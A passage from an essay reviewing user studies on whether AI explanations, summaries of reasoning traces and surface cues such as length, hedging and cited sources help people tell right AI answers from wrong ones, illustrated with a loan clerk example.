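To catch a shared mistake, the clerk needs something she can check without relying on the belief that misled her. Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Whether it accurately describes how the AI reached that answer is largely irrelevant.

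A highlighted path through a maze makes an AI's answer easy to check. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but checking a marked route only requires following the line and looking for walls. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. If no wall blocks the route, the reader knows that the exit is right. If a wall does block it, she still doesn't know whether the exit is wrong, because another route could lead there.

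The dark red cell in the coloured table on the clerk's screen shows that missed payments counted heavily towards "decline". However long she studies the table, she can't learn from it whether the applicant would repay the loan. In terms of the rule, the table takes little effort to read, but p is close to zero. The written maze directions, by contrast, contained everything needed to check the answer but took too much effort to use.

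Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a reader check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld give two examples that use highlighted text. In one, the AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source, which is enough to confirm the answer. In the other, it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so someone who reads only them will accept a wrong answer.

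Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five cases, which involved mazes and various kinds of question answering. In all five, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when the person saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped.

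The split between explanations that allow verification and those that don't is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. Independent raters who did not know the results might have classified some of them differently.

A more basic objection is that evidence can improve a decision without proving anything. An explanation might draw a doctor's attention to a shadow on an X-ray that makes one diagnosis more likely without confirming it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to measure how much information could improve decisions. They compare someone who makes perfect use of the information in each case with someone who ignores it and always takes the single action that works best overall. For a medical decision based on chest X-rays and other patient data, perfect use would raise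 the score by about 25%. The explanations they tested carried much less information than that by themselves, so most of the benefit would have to come from helping doctors make better use of the patient data.

Fok and Weld accept some of this. They describe verification as a spectrum and agree that an explanation can expose a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But explanations have a poor record in practice. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, and the meta-analysis found no significant improvement from them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

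*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiability more directly by asking 19 students to judge whether a language model's answers to competition-style maths problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which isn't evidence that justifications do harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

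The researchers also had language models judge the answers. When the models had no chance to work through the problem first, the justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. This fits the maze results, where explanations helped most when people would have struggled to do the task themselves. The students could already judge most of the answers unaided, so the justifications could help them less.

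Zhu and colleagues then looked for ways to make justifications easier to check, again with language models as the judges. Adding information from outside the original justification helped, but rewriting it in a different style did not. For maths problems, this information came from comparing the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out inconsistencies. For factual questions, it came from external fact-checks.

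The loan clerk can check the payment record against the file, but nobody can look up whether the applicant will repay, which is what she most wants to know. For this reason, Fok and Weld count loan decisions among the tasks that may have no verifiable answer.

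## Experiments with shortened explanations: glances, icons and summaries

People skip explanations that take too much effort to read, so an obvious remedy is to shorten them. This lowers c in the previous section's rule, but it may also lower p by removing whatever would have shown the reader that the answer was wrong. Researchers have tried cutting explanations down to sketches, icons, highlighting, summaries and extracts, though some measured only how fast people decided or how often they agreed with the AI.

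### Pictures seen for a fraction of a second

In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) gave people the least time. Their AI labels the expression on a photographed face as surprised, happy, neutral, sad, disgusted or angry. To explain the label, their program draws the face in 24 strokes, favouring the lines that contributed most to that label, such as a raised eyebrow or the wrinkles around a nose.

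In the main experiment, 176 people each looked at 72 pictures for 33 to 167 milliseconds at a time. After each one, they chose which of the six expressions it conveyed and which facial movements they had noticed. The pictures included SketchXplain sketches, plain outlines of the features, and sketches by an older program not designed to explain anything. There were also saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that counted most towards the AI's label, as well as the original photos and partly masked photos showing only the important regions.

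At 33 milliseconds, people picked the AI's label more often from an outline or a SketchXplain sketch than from the photo itself, perhaps because a photo has too much detail to take in so quickly. The photo did best at longer exposures. Of the explanations, SketchXplain sketches best conveyed the facial movements at every exposure above 33 milliseconds. Bare saliency maps did worst, and more time did not help people read the label from them. In a preliminary study of 80 people with exposures of up to 500 milliseconds, the researchers found no significant differences between exposures of 167 milliseconds or longer. People probably took in most of the information they could within the first 167 milliseconds, although a study of that size could miss small gains.

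Saliency maps were at a disadvantage in this comparison because participants saw the coloured blobs without the photo. Normally a heat map lies over the photo, so the viewer can see that the red patch is on the mouth. People did better with the masked photos, but they could read the expression directly from the visible parts of the face.

More importantly, the experiment tested whether people grasped the AI's label, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well people spot the AI's errors. Sketches that make the label easier to grasp might even make errors harder to spot, because the program adjusts its strokes to match both the photo and the AI's label. If the AI mistakes a sad face for a disgusted one, the program nudges the sketch towards disgust, and a participant who glanced at it and answered "disgusted" would be marked correct. The nudge may be slight, since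 the label has only a tenth of the photo's weight and the program ignores it for the last 30% of the drawing process. Still, a sketch that conveys a wrong label quickly and clearly doesn't help viewers unless they can compare it with the photo.

Faces are also an unusually easy case, because nearly everyone can read them. The researchers made sketches for skin cancer diagnoses too, but did not run a timed test with them, because lay people would have needed a lot of training to recognise the signs. Instead they interviewed ten people without medical training, who worked through the signs deliberately. One found that the new sketches took longer to understand than a plain outline. Another saw that a sketch by the older program cut a mole in half, and inferred that the mole might be asymmetrical, a warning sign of melanoma.

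### Four icons on a smartwatch

Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, studied decisions that people might really make at a glance. Their 44 participants watched 30-second videos from head-mounted cameras and imagined that they were wearing the camera. A simulated smartwatch then recommended a next action on a device, such as searching for a cooking video, and participants accepted or dismissed the recommendation.

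Each person made ten decisions in each of four conditions. One gave the recommendation without an explanation, and another added a scrollable text explanation. The third replaced the text with four icons and a few words, giving the person's likely goal, activity, location and the object they were handling. The last used the same icons but showed them automatically only when the AI was unsure, and otherwise hid them behind a button.

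Compared with no explanation, the text added about 4.6 seconds to each decision and the permanent icons added about 1.9 seconds. Participants rated the icons 0.8 points less effortful to read than the text on a seven-point scale, and felt they understood the AI about equally well with either. But they were half a point less satisfied with the icons, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and 23 of the 44 said the icons or the connection between them were hard to follow.

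With permanent icons, people accepted about 7 percentage points more recommendations than they did with the text or with no explanation. Wang and colleagues report only the overall rate, so it is unclear whether people accepted more bad recommendations. If half the recommendations were bad, the rise could mean that people accepted 14 percentage points more of the good ones and no more of the bad ones, or the other way round. The researchers could have looked into this, because half of the recommendations in each condition were ones the AI was unsure about, and three people who rated samples of these and of the others thought these much less likely to be correct. The researchers worry that the icons produced "superficial trust based on simplicity rather than understanding".

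Icons on a smartwatch let people check what the AI has assumed, even if they can't check its recommendation. The wearer knows where she is and what she is holding, so if the watch shows a kitchen when she is in the garage, she can see at once that the AI has misread the situation. Participants would have had chances to notice such errors, since about a quarter of the AI's guesses about location scored 3 or less out of 7 for plausibility in a check of 27 videos. But without separate figures for good and bad recommendations, we can't tell whether participants used the icons this way.

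### Highlighting against written reasoning

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's comment to a student was effective praise, meaning sincere, specific praise for effort rather than talent. GPT-4 gave verdicts that were right 80% of the time. Some came with highlighting of the words that met the standard, and some with written reasoning.

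The table combines the two groups of participants. Discrimination is the gap between the two acceptance columns. In the "No AI" row, "accepted" means a person's own judgment matched the verdict the AI would have given.

| What people saw | Time per judgment | Accuracy | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.9 s | 70.5% | 76.3% | 52.6% | 24 points |
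| Verdict only | 6.4 s | 72.3% | 83.0% | 70.8% | 12 points |
| Verdict and highlighting | 11.8 s | 73.5% | 85.0% | 72.4% | 13 points |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 11.1 s | 73.7% | 86.5% | 77.4% | 9 points |
| Verdict and both | 12.0 s | 74.9% | 87.9% | 77.9% | 10 points |

People took as long with the highlighting as with the written reasoning, even though highlighting looks like something they could take in at a glance. Each added about five seconds compared with the verdict alone, and neither improved accuracy significantly. Perhaps the highlighting prompted people to reread the comment. It also marked only what was good about the praise, so it could not show them what was missing.

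Written reasoning made people accept significantly more of both the right and the wrong verdicts. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. This favours highlighting if the aim is to avoid persuading people of wrong answers, but people could have got the same result in half the time by looking at the verdict alone.

Showing people the AI's verdict made the biggest difference in the table. It cut discrimination by about half, and none of the explanations restored it. As in the Bremen study, people still became slightly more accurate just by following the AI more often. Chen and colleagues may have encouraged this by making the AI's first five verdicts correct, so that participants would not lose confidence in it.

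### Does a summary do the work of a full trace?

Language models can produce far more text than a few highlighted words, and their makers already shorten it. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the model's reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. Their experiment with hard science and mathematics problems therefore tests shortening more directly. One group saw the full trace from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and another saw a summary of it by a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. The other groups saw the answer alone, an argument for it, or arguments for and against it.

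Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so each discrimination score has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | −8 to 20 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 3 to 29 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 2 to 28 |
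| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 8 to 34 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 7 to 34 |

In each group that saw an explanation, people could probably tell right answers from wrong ones a little better than chance. Those who saw only the answer may not have been able to tell them apart at all. But none of the differences between groups is large enough to rule out luck. People who saw the full trace did 15 points better than those who saw only the answer, with a margin of error of about 19. Even combined, the four groups that saw an explanation led by only 12 points, with a margin of about 15. The 6-point difference between the full trace and its summary could easily be due to chance, and detecting it reliably would take something like 20 times as many judgments.

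These calculations treat every judgment as independent, but each person made eight judgments, and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. The true margins may therefore be wider.

The results for the full trace are the clearest reason to doubt Palod and colleagues' claim that traces are "persuasive but not informative". An informative explanation should raise acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones. Compared with the bare answer, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points, just outside the margin of error, and acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%.

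The paper also states that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but its results contradict this. False trust was 47.3% with no explanation and lower with every kind of explanation, including the full trace (41.9%) and the one-sided argument (43.9%). The experiment was probably too small to show whether any of these explanations is informative, or whether a summary is worse than a trace.

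The arguments for and against deserve a larger test. They reached the same 21 points as the full trace, but people accepted wrong answers less often, which is preferable when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

The people who had the full trace probably did not read it closely either. The researchers expected the session to take about 20 minutes, including the questionnaires, so participants had at most two and a half minutes per problem. That is enough time to read about 600 words at an ordinary speed. If the traces were longer than that, these participants were skimming them.

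### Who can use a summary

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answer correctly.

| | Knew it immediately | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Argument for it | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
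| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries seem to have worked for people who knew the answer to the problem but not for those who might have solved it. The published percentages fit 24 judgments in the summary group by people who knew the answer, 83 by people who might have solved the problem and 93 by people who could not. Calculated from those counts, discrimination was about 57 points for people who knew the answer and 2 points for those who might have solved it, so the latter were practically guessing.

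But the people who knew the answer don't seem to have needed the summary, since they did just as well with the AI's answer alone. They had written down their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they only had to compare the two.

People who were half-sure did worse with the summary than with any other explanation. Someone who knows roughly how to approach a physics problem might use the steps in a full trace to complete her own attempt and find where it differs from the AI's. A summary such as "the model applied conservation of energy and solved for the velocity" leaves out the steps she needs, and it may reassure her because she would have started the same way. A person who could not follow the steps anyway would lose less without them. But the summary figure is based on only 83 judgments, and its 12-point deficit against the arguments for and against has a margin of about 15 points,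 so this is still only a good hypothesis for another experiment.

### Formats people like, and formats in which they find errors

Instead of cutting the reasoning, designers can keep the steps and organise them so that readers get the gist sooner. Lim and colleagues compared six ways of setting out reasoning by GPT-5. Besides a direct answer and plain numbered steps, they tried:

- the most common result of several attempts, with a score for how many agreed
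- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of subproblems
- a general template filled in with the details of the problem

Each participant looked at one problem in all six formats and searched for planted errors.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
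| Several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The plan was the most popular format, but people located only 57% of the errors in it, against 95.5% in the plain steps. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, even though the numbers are small (the percentages fit 12 out of 21 and 21 out of 22). One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that readers who have approved the plan check its execution less carefully, and the wrong calculation is in the execution.

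Structure does not always make errors harder to find, since people located 90.5% of them in the subproblems format. Lim and colleagues emphasise that this format also produced the most false alarms, at 2.7 times the rate for plain steps. But 50 participants each judged every format once, so those rates probably represent 5 false alarms out of 24 and 2 out of 26, and a difference of three judgments is weak evidence.

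The direct answer is the shortest of the six formats, and people located 60% of its errors. That fits the idea that removing steps hides mistakes, but the researchers admit that planting errors works poorly in a format with so few steps.

People were bad at predicting which format would help them. When asked which one gave them the most confidence in their decisions, 16 chose the plan, 15 the subproblems and 4 the plain steps. Similarly, participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full trace 56.5%. They accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (56% versus 67%). A designer who chose between a summary and a full trace by asking users which they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

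### A document, three passages or an AI's explanation

The best evidence on shortening explanations comes from an experiment in which people could check the AI's answers against a source outside the AI. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency, gave 162 people a table of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The facts included where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found. On average, 30% of them were wrong, and the researchers edited the wrong ones to match the right ones in format and level of detail.

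A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, chosen by a standard search program. The rest saw a language model's explanation but not the article.

Irons and colleagues report how many answers people accepted and how many they judged correctly, so we can work out how many wrong answers they accepted. Of every 100 answers, 70 were right and 30 were wrong. The group with the AI explanation accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly. If w is the number of wrong answers they accepted, they accepted 86.5 − w right answers and rejected 30 − w wrong ones. These add up to their 80.8 correct judgments, so 116.5 − 2w = 80.8, and w is about 17.9, or nearly 60% of the wrong answers.

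| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 90.9% | 84.1% | 98.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26.3% | 19.3% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 65 points | 65 points | 39 points |

Accuracy was about the same in all three groups, and the differences are not statistically significant. But the group with the AI explanation reached 81% by accepting nearly every answer, when accepting every answer would have given 70%. They missed more than twice as many errors as the group with the full article, and were just as confident in their judgments. The group with the three passages took 28% less time than the group with the full article and was just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

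The design put the AI explanation at a disadvantage. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, although for some wrong answers it explained why they were wrong instead. But they told participants that a different AI would "check the answer and explain why it thinks the answer is correct or not". Participants who believed this had good reason to trust the explanation, and they had no article to check it against. An explanation with a link to its source might do better, at least among people who follow the link.

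The passages also had a weakness, which appeared in an exploratory analysis that separated simple answers, such as the location of a study, from lists and summaries, such as its main findings or recommendations. For simple answers, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the passages, but that difference could be due to chance. People with the passages accepted fewer of these longer answers than people with the article, possibly because they rejected some correct ones that the three paragraphs did not fully cover.

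These results apply to people who opened the supporting material. Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's responses to an article if the participant had not opened the material or, in the two shortened conditions, had opened it for fewer than four of the five answers.

### What a short version has to keep

Suppose the AI declines the clerk's loan application because of "three missed payments", but the file shows only two. If the summary just mentions "a poor payment record", she won't find the mistake however closely she reads it. A summary that gives the number is just as short, and she can check it against the file in a few seconds. An extract from the file with the dates of the two missed payments is even better, because she already has the evidence in front of her.

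So a short explanation can be as useful as a long one if it keeps the detail that would contradict a wrong answer. But nobody knows in advance which detail that will be. If the summarising program could detect a wrong number of payments, for example, it could correct it. A summary of how the AI reached its answer will also consist mostly of the steps that led to it, and may leave out the doubts and abandoned attempts that would have made a reader suspicious.

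Extracts from the original document avoid part of this problem, because the AI didn't write them. They work well when one passage is enough to answer the question, but less well when the evidence is scattered. If the applicant's 9,000-euro debt appears in two parts of the file and the AI has counted it twice, the clerk needs to see both entries together, since each looks fine on its own.

Omissions are even harder to catch. The file might contain a letter in which the applicant's old bank admits that it recorded the missed payments by mistake. If the AI overlooked the letter, a search for passages that match its answer could easily overlook it too, particularly if the letter uses the phrase "an administrative error" and never mentions missed payments. The clerk would have to go through the file herself to find it.

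## What surface cues tell readers, and how they mislead

Even a clerk with no time to read a summary can use surface cues. Any cue that helps show whether the AI is right is worth using, but she risks relying on cues that are unrelated to its accuracy.

A cue's validity is how well it predicts whether the AI is right, and its use is how much people rely on it. Suppose the AI is again right on 70 of 100 applications, and the clerk distrusts short explanations. She rejects the AI's answers on the 30 applications with the shortest explanations and accepts the other 70.

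| How length relates to accuracy | Right answers among the 30 short ones | Correct decisions (of 100) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI writes less when it has little to go on | 12 | 76 | 43 points |
| Length has nothing to do with accuracy | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| The AI writes more when it is struggling | 27 | 46 | −29 points |

She behaves the same way in every row, but her results range from better than accepting everything to far worse. She can't tell which row she is in unless she later finds out which answers were right.

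Experiments are much better at measuring whether people use a cue than whether the cue is reliable. To test whether people rely on length, researchers attach both long and short explanations to right and wrong answers alike, so that length is unrelated to correctness within the experiment. If people respond to length anyway, they clearly use it as a cue. But length might still help them judge answers from a real system.

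Most of the figures in the next table come from three experiments. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length and wording of explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) varied whether an answer came with an explanation and with links to sources. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* let some participants see whether two separate AI verdicts on the same case agreed.

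| Cue | Did it track whether the AI was right? | Did people rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation is present | No | Yes. They accepted 11 points more right answers and 5 points more wrong ones. |
| Length | No | Yes. Longer explanations made them more confident. |
| Hedging | Only when it matched the model's own confidence | Yes, strongly |
| Sources are present | No, though what the sources said usually did | Yes. They accepted 6 points more right answers and 10 points fewer wrong ones. |
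| A contradiction | Yes, but only 3 of 12 wrong explanations had one | Somewhat. They accepted 70% of wrong answers with one and 83% of those with a consistent explanation. |
| Two AI verdicts agree | No | Yes. They accepted 9 points more right answers and 13 points more wrong ones. |

### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists studied the effect of empty reasons long before anyone tried them on AI users. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

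| People who agreed | 5 pages | 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the request was for five pages, but it made no difference when the request was for 20. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes people's response to the smaller request as a mindless state that ends when complying has more serious consequences. If the same holds for AI explanations, an empty one should sway the clerk more on a routine application than on one that could get her into trouble.

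The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. The percentages for the five-page request are consistent with 14 of 15 people complying when given the empty reason and 9 of 15 when given none, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance by itself. A 2024 post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, counts more than 1,500 citations of the paper and reports finding one replication. That paper, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), describes four studies that used the same method. In the first, with 82 people at copying machines, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, so people must have taken in some of the content.

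In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with a prototype that recommended food to 30 people, giving each person no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They concluded that empty explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones. But they measured how much trust people reported, not whether people followed the recommendations. With about ten people in each group, they could also have missed even a large difference between the empty and real explanations.

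Other experiments suggest that a poor explanation can be worse than none. In an earlier study by the Bremen researchers, *My, my, how can I resist you?*, participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

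People seem to check whether an explanation looks roughly sensible before trusting it, rather than trusting it just because it is there. They can do this at a glance, and an empty explanation can pass if little is at stake. Explanations from language models pass nearly every time because the models write fluent, relevant text whether or not the answer is right.

Comparing answers may make people more demanding. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people trusted a language model's responses about equally, whatever type of explanation came with them. When they could compare several responses, they preferred those with explanations, and false explanations lowered their trust. The loan clerk can't make this comparison because only one explanation is shown at a time.

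### Length and tone

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate, based on a language model's explanation, the chance that its answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from high school to professional level. A third model answered trivia questions. The paper calls it GPT-4o but gives the technical name of the smaller GPT-4o mini. All three are well behind current models.

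In the main experiment on length, 179 people saw long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words), or about nine words that gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right.

People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read longer explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word statements.

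The researchers take this as a sign of shallow reading, but close reading might not have helped these participants much. They had little specialist knowledge, and they were right only 33% of the time when their answer to a multiple-choice question differed from the model's. Someone who can't judge the physics in a 100-word explanation may have no better cue than its length.

Length is a reasonable cue when a person is explaining something, since someone who knows a subject well can usually say more about it. But a language model can write 100 fluent words in defence of a guess.

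Reasoning traces could be different, because a model may keep writing when its attempts keep failing. A long trace would then be a warning, and a clerk who finds it reassuring would be in the bottom row of the first table. But hard problems may also need long traces even when the model gets them right. To use length as a cue, a designer would have to check how it relates to accuracy for that particular model, among problems of similar difficulty.

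Tone can influence people even when length stays about the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a class and whether people earned more than a certain income. A quarter of the 320 participants saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. To discourage skimming, the text usually appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it was complete.

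Only the neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often than they did when shown its prediction alone. The persuasive explanations came close to a significant increase, but the extreme ones did not. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more often as the explanations became more persuasive. The extreme texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so people may have treated the tone itself as a reason for doubt.

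Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. This may be because people accepted more of the AI's predictions, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. That explanation comes from an analysis that Marusich and colleagues did not plan in advance, so it needs to be replicated. Participants learned whether they had been right after each of 20 decisions, but those with explanations were still no more accurate than those without.

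### Sources that people open and sources they only see

Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory. They took facts from two National Geographic Kids books and kept 12 two-option questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. Each of the 308 participants in the main experiment answered eight of them with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

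| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 points |

The first score is negative because of how the researchers chose the questions. Most people's first guess was wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible to them than its right ones.

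Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, which Kim and colleagues present as a risk. But explanations did not make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That ability rose by 6 points, which could be chance, since the margin of error was about 9 points. Sources raised it by 16 points, with a margin of about 10.

The links were real and mostly led to accurate information, but they appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so participants couldn't tell whether an answer was correct just by seeing that it had sources. They had to open the links to learn anything from them, and most never did.

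| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 72.7% | 80.5% | −8 points |
| Sources shown but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1 point |
| Sources opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 19 points |

Most of the benefit appeared when people opened a source. Those people may have been more careful to begin with, so opening a source may not have caused all of the benefit. But the links are unlikely to have helped much just by being on the screen.

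Some participants treated the mere presence of links as evidence. One called an answer without links "a red flag", and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. In this experiment that was a mistake, since Theta was just as likely to be right without links. Judging answers by whether they have links could be a good policy with a system that gives sources only when it has found some. It could also backfire, since in an audit cited by Kim and colleagues, AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made claims that their sources did not support.

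### Does noticing a contradiction take close reading?

A contradiction is a good reason to doubt an explanation, and readers can recognise one without knowing the subject. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers.

The contradictions were not all equally easy to notice:

- Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.
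- Asked whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, it answered skin, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
- Asked whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, it answered yes, then mentioned that echidnas don't.

A reader might notice the two percentages by skimming, but to catch the mistake about Brazil, she has to find both population figures, see that one is about half the other, and remember that the question was about two thirds.

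Every explanation was under 180 words, and the researchers expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions. Yet people accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. If everyone who noticed a contradiction rejected the answer, and everyone else behaved as they did with a consistent explanation, about one person in six noticed. The true share could be higher, because some people may have noticed and accepted the answer anyway.

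The paper also states that people relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. The acceptance rates were 69.7% and about 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The contradictions may only have cancelled the extra trust that an explanation brings. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the result comes from three questions, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been less tempting.

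A reader who finds no contradiction in an explanation has learned very little about whether the answer is right. Suppose the loan clerk's AI is wrong 30% of the time and, like Theta, contradicts itself when explaining a quarter of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Even if the clerk reads closely enough to find every contradiction, 24% of the answers explained without one would still be wrong.

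### Two verdicts from the same AI

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict based on both the photos and the technical specifications. Half the participants also saw its conclusions from the photos alone and from the specifications alone.

The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the overall verdict was right, but people found it reassuring. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of the overall verdict from 70.8% to 80.0% when it was right and from 62.5% to 75.0% when it was wrong. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

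Outside the experiment, disagreement between two verdicts may well be a sign that the case is difficult. But agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct when both come from the same model, because it can make the same mistake twice.

Written explanations had a milder effect in the same experiment. They raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people were no better at rejecting wrong advice. People who saw only the overall verdict made the correct decision 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for people who also saw the separate verdicts and explanations. The two groups' ability to tell right advice from wrong was almost the same, at about 12 and 13 points. As in the Bremen study, the gain came from following the AI more often.

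### Making a cue trustworthy

A designer can make a cue trustworthy if the system has some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong and the cue changes with that information. Hedging is the obvious candidate for such a cue. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure".

The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, this confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information in the models' confidence did not reach them.

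The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They had assigned the wording at random, so some low-confidence answers happened to have explanations that expressed uncertainty. When they kept only the matching cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations.

This is a reasonable simulation, but nobody in the study used a system that always hedged honestly. Participants saw a mix of matched and mismatched wording, and the researchers used the same data to choose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". People might rely on hedging even more once they learned it was reliable.

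Better judgments about the AI did not lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Learning that the AI's answer is probably wrong doesn't tell a person which of the three other options is right. The clerk has only two options, so a warning could help her more. But she should reject a hedged answer outright only if hedged answers are wrong more than half the time. If they are wrong 40% of the time, she would do better to open the file when she sees a hedge.

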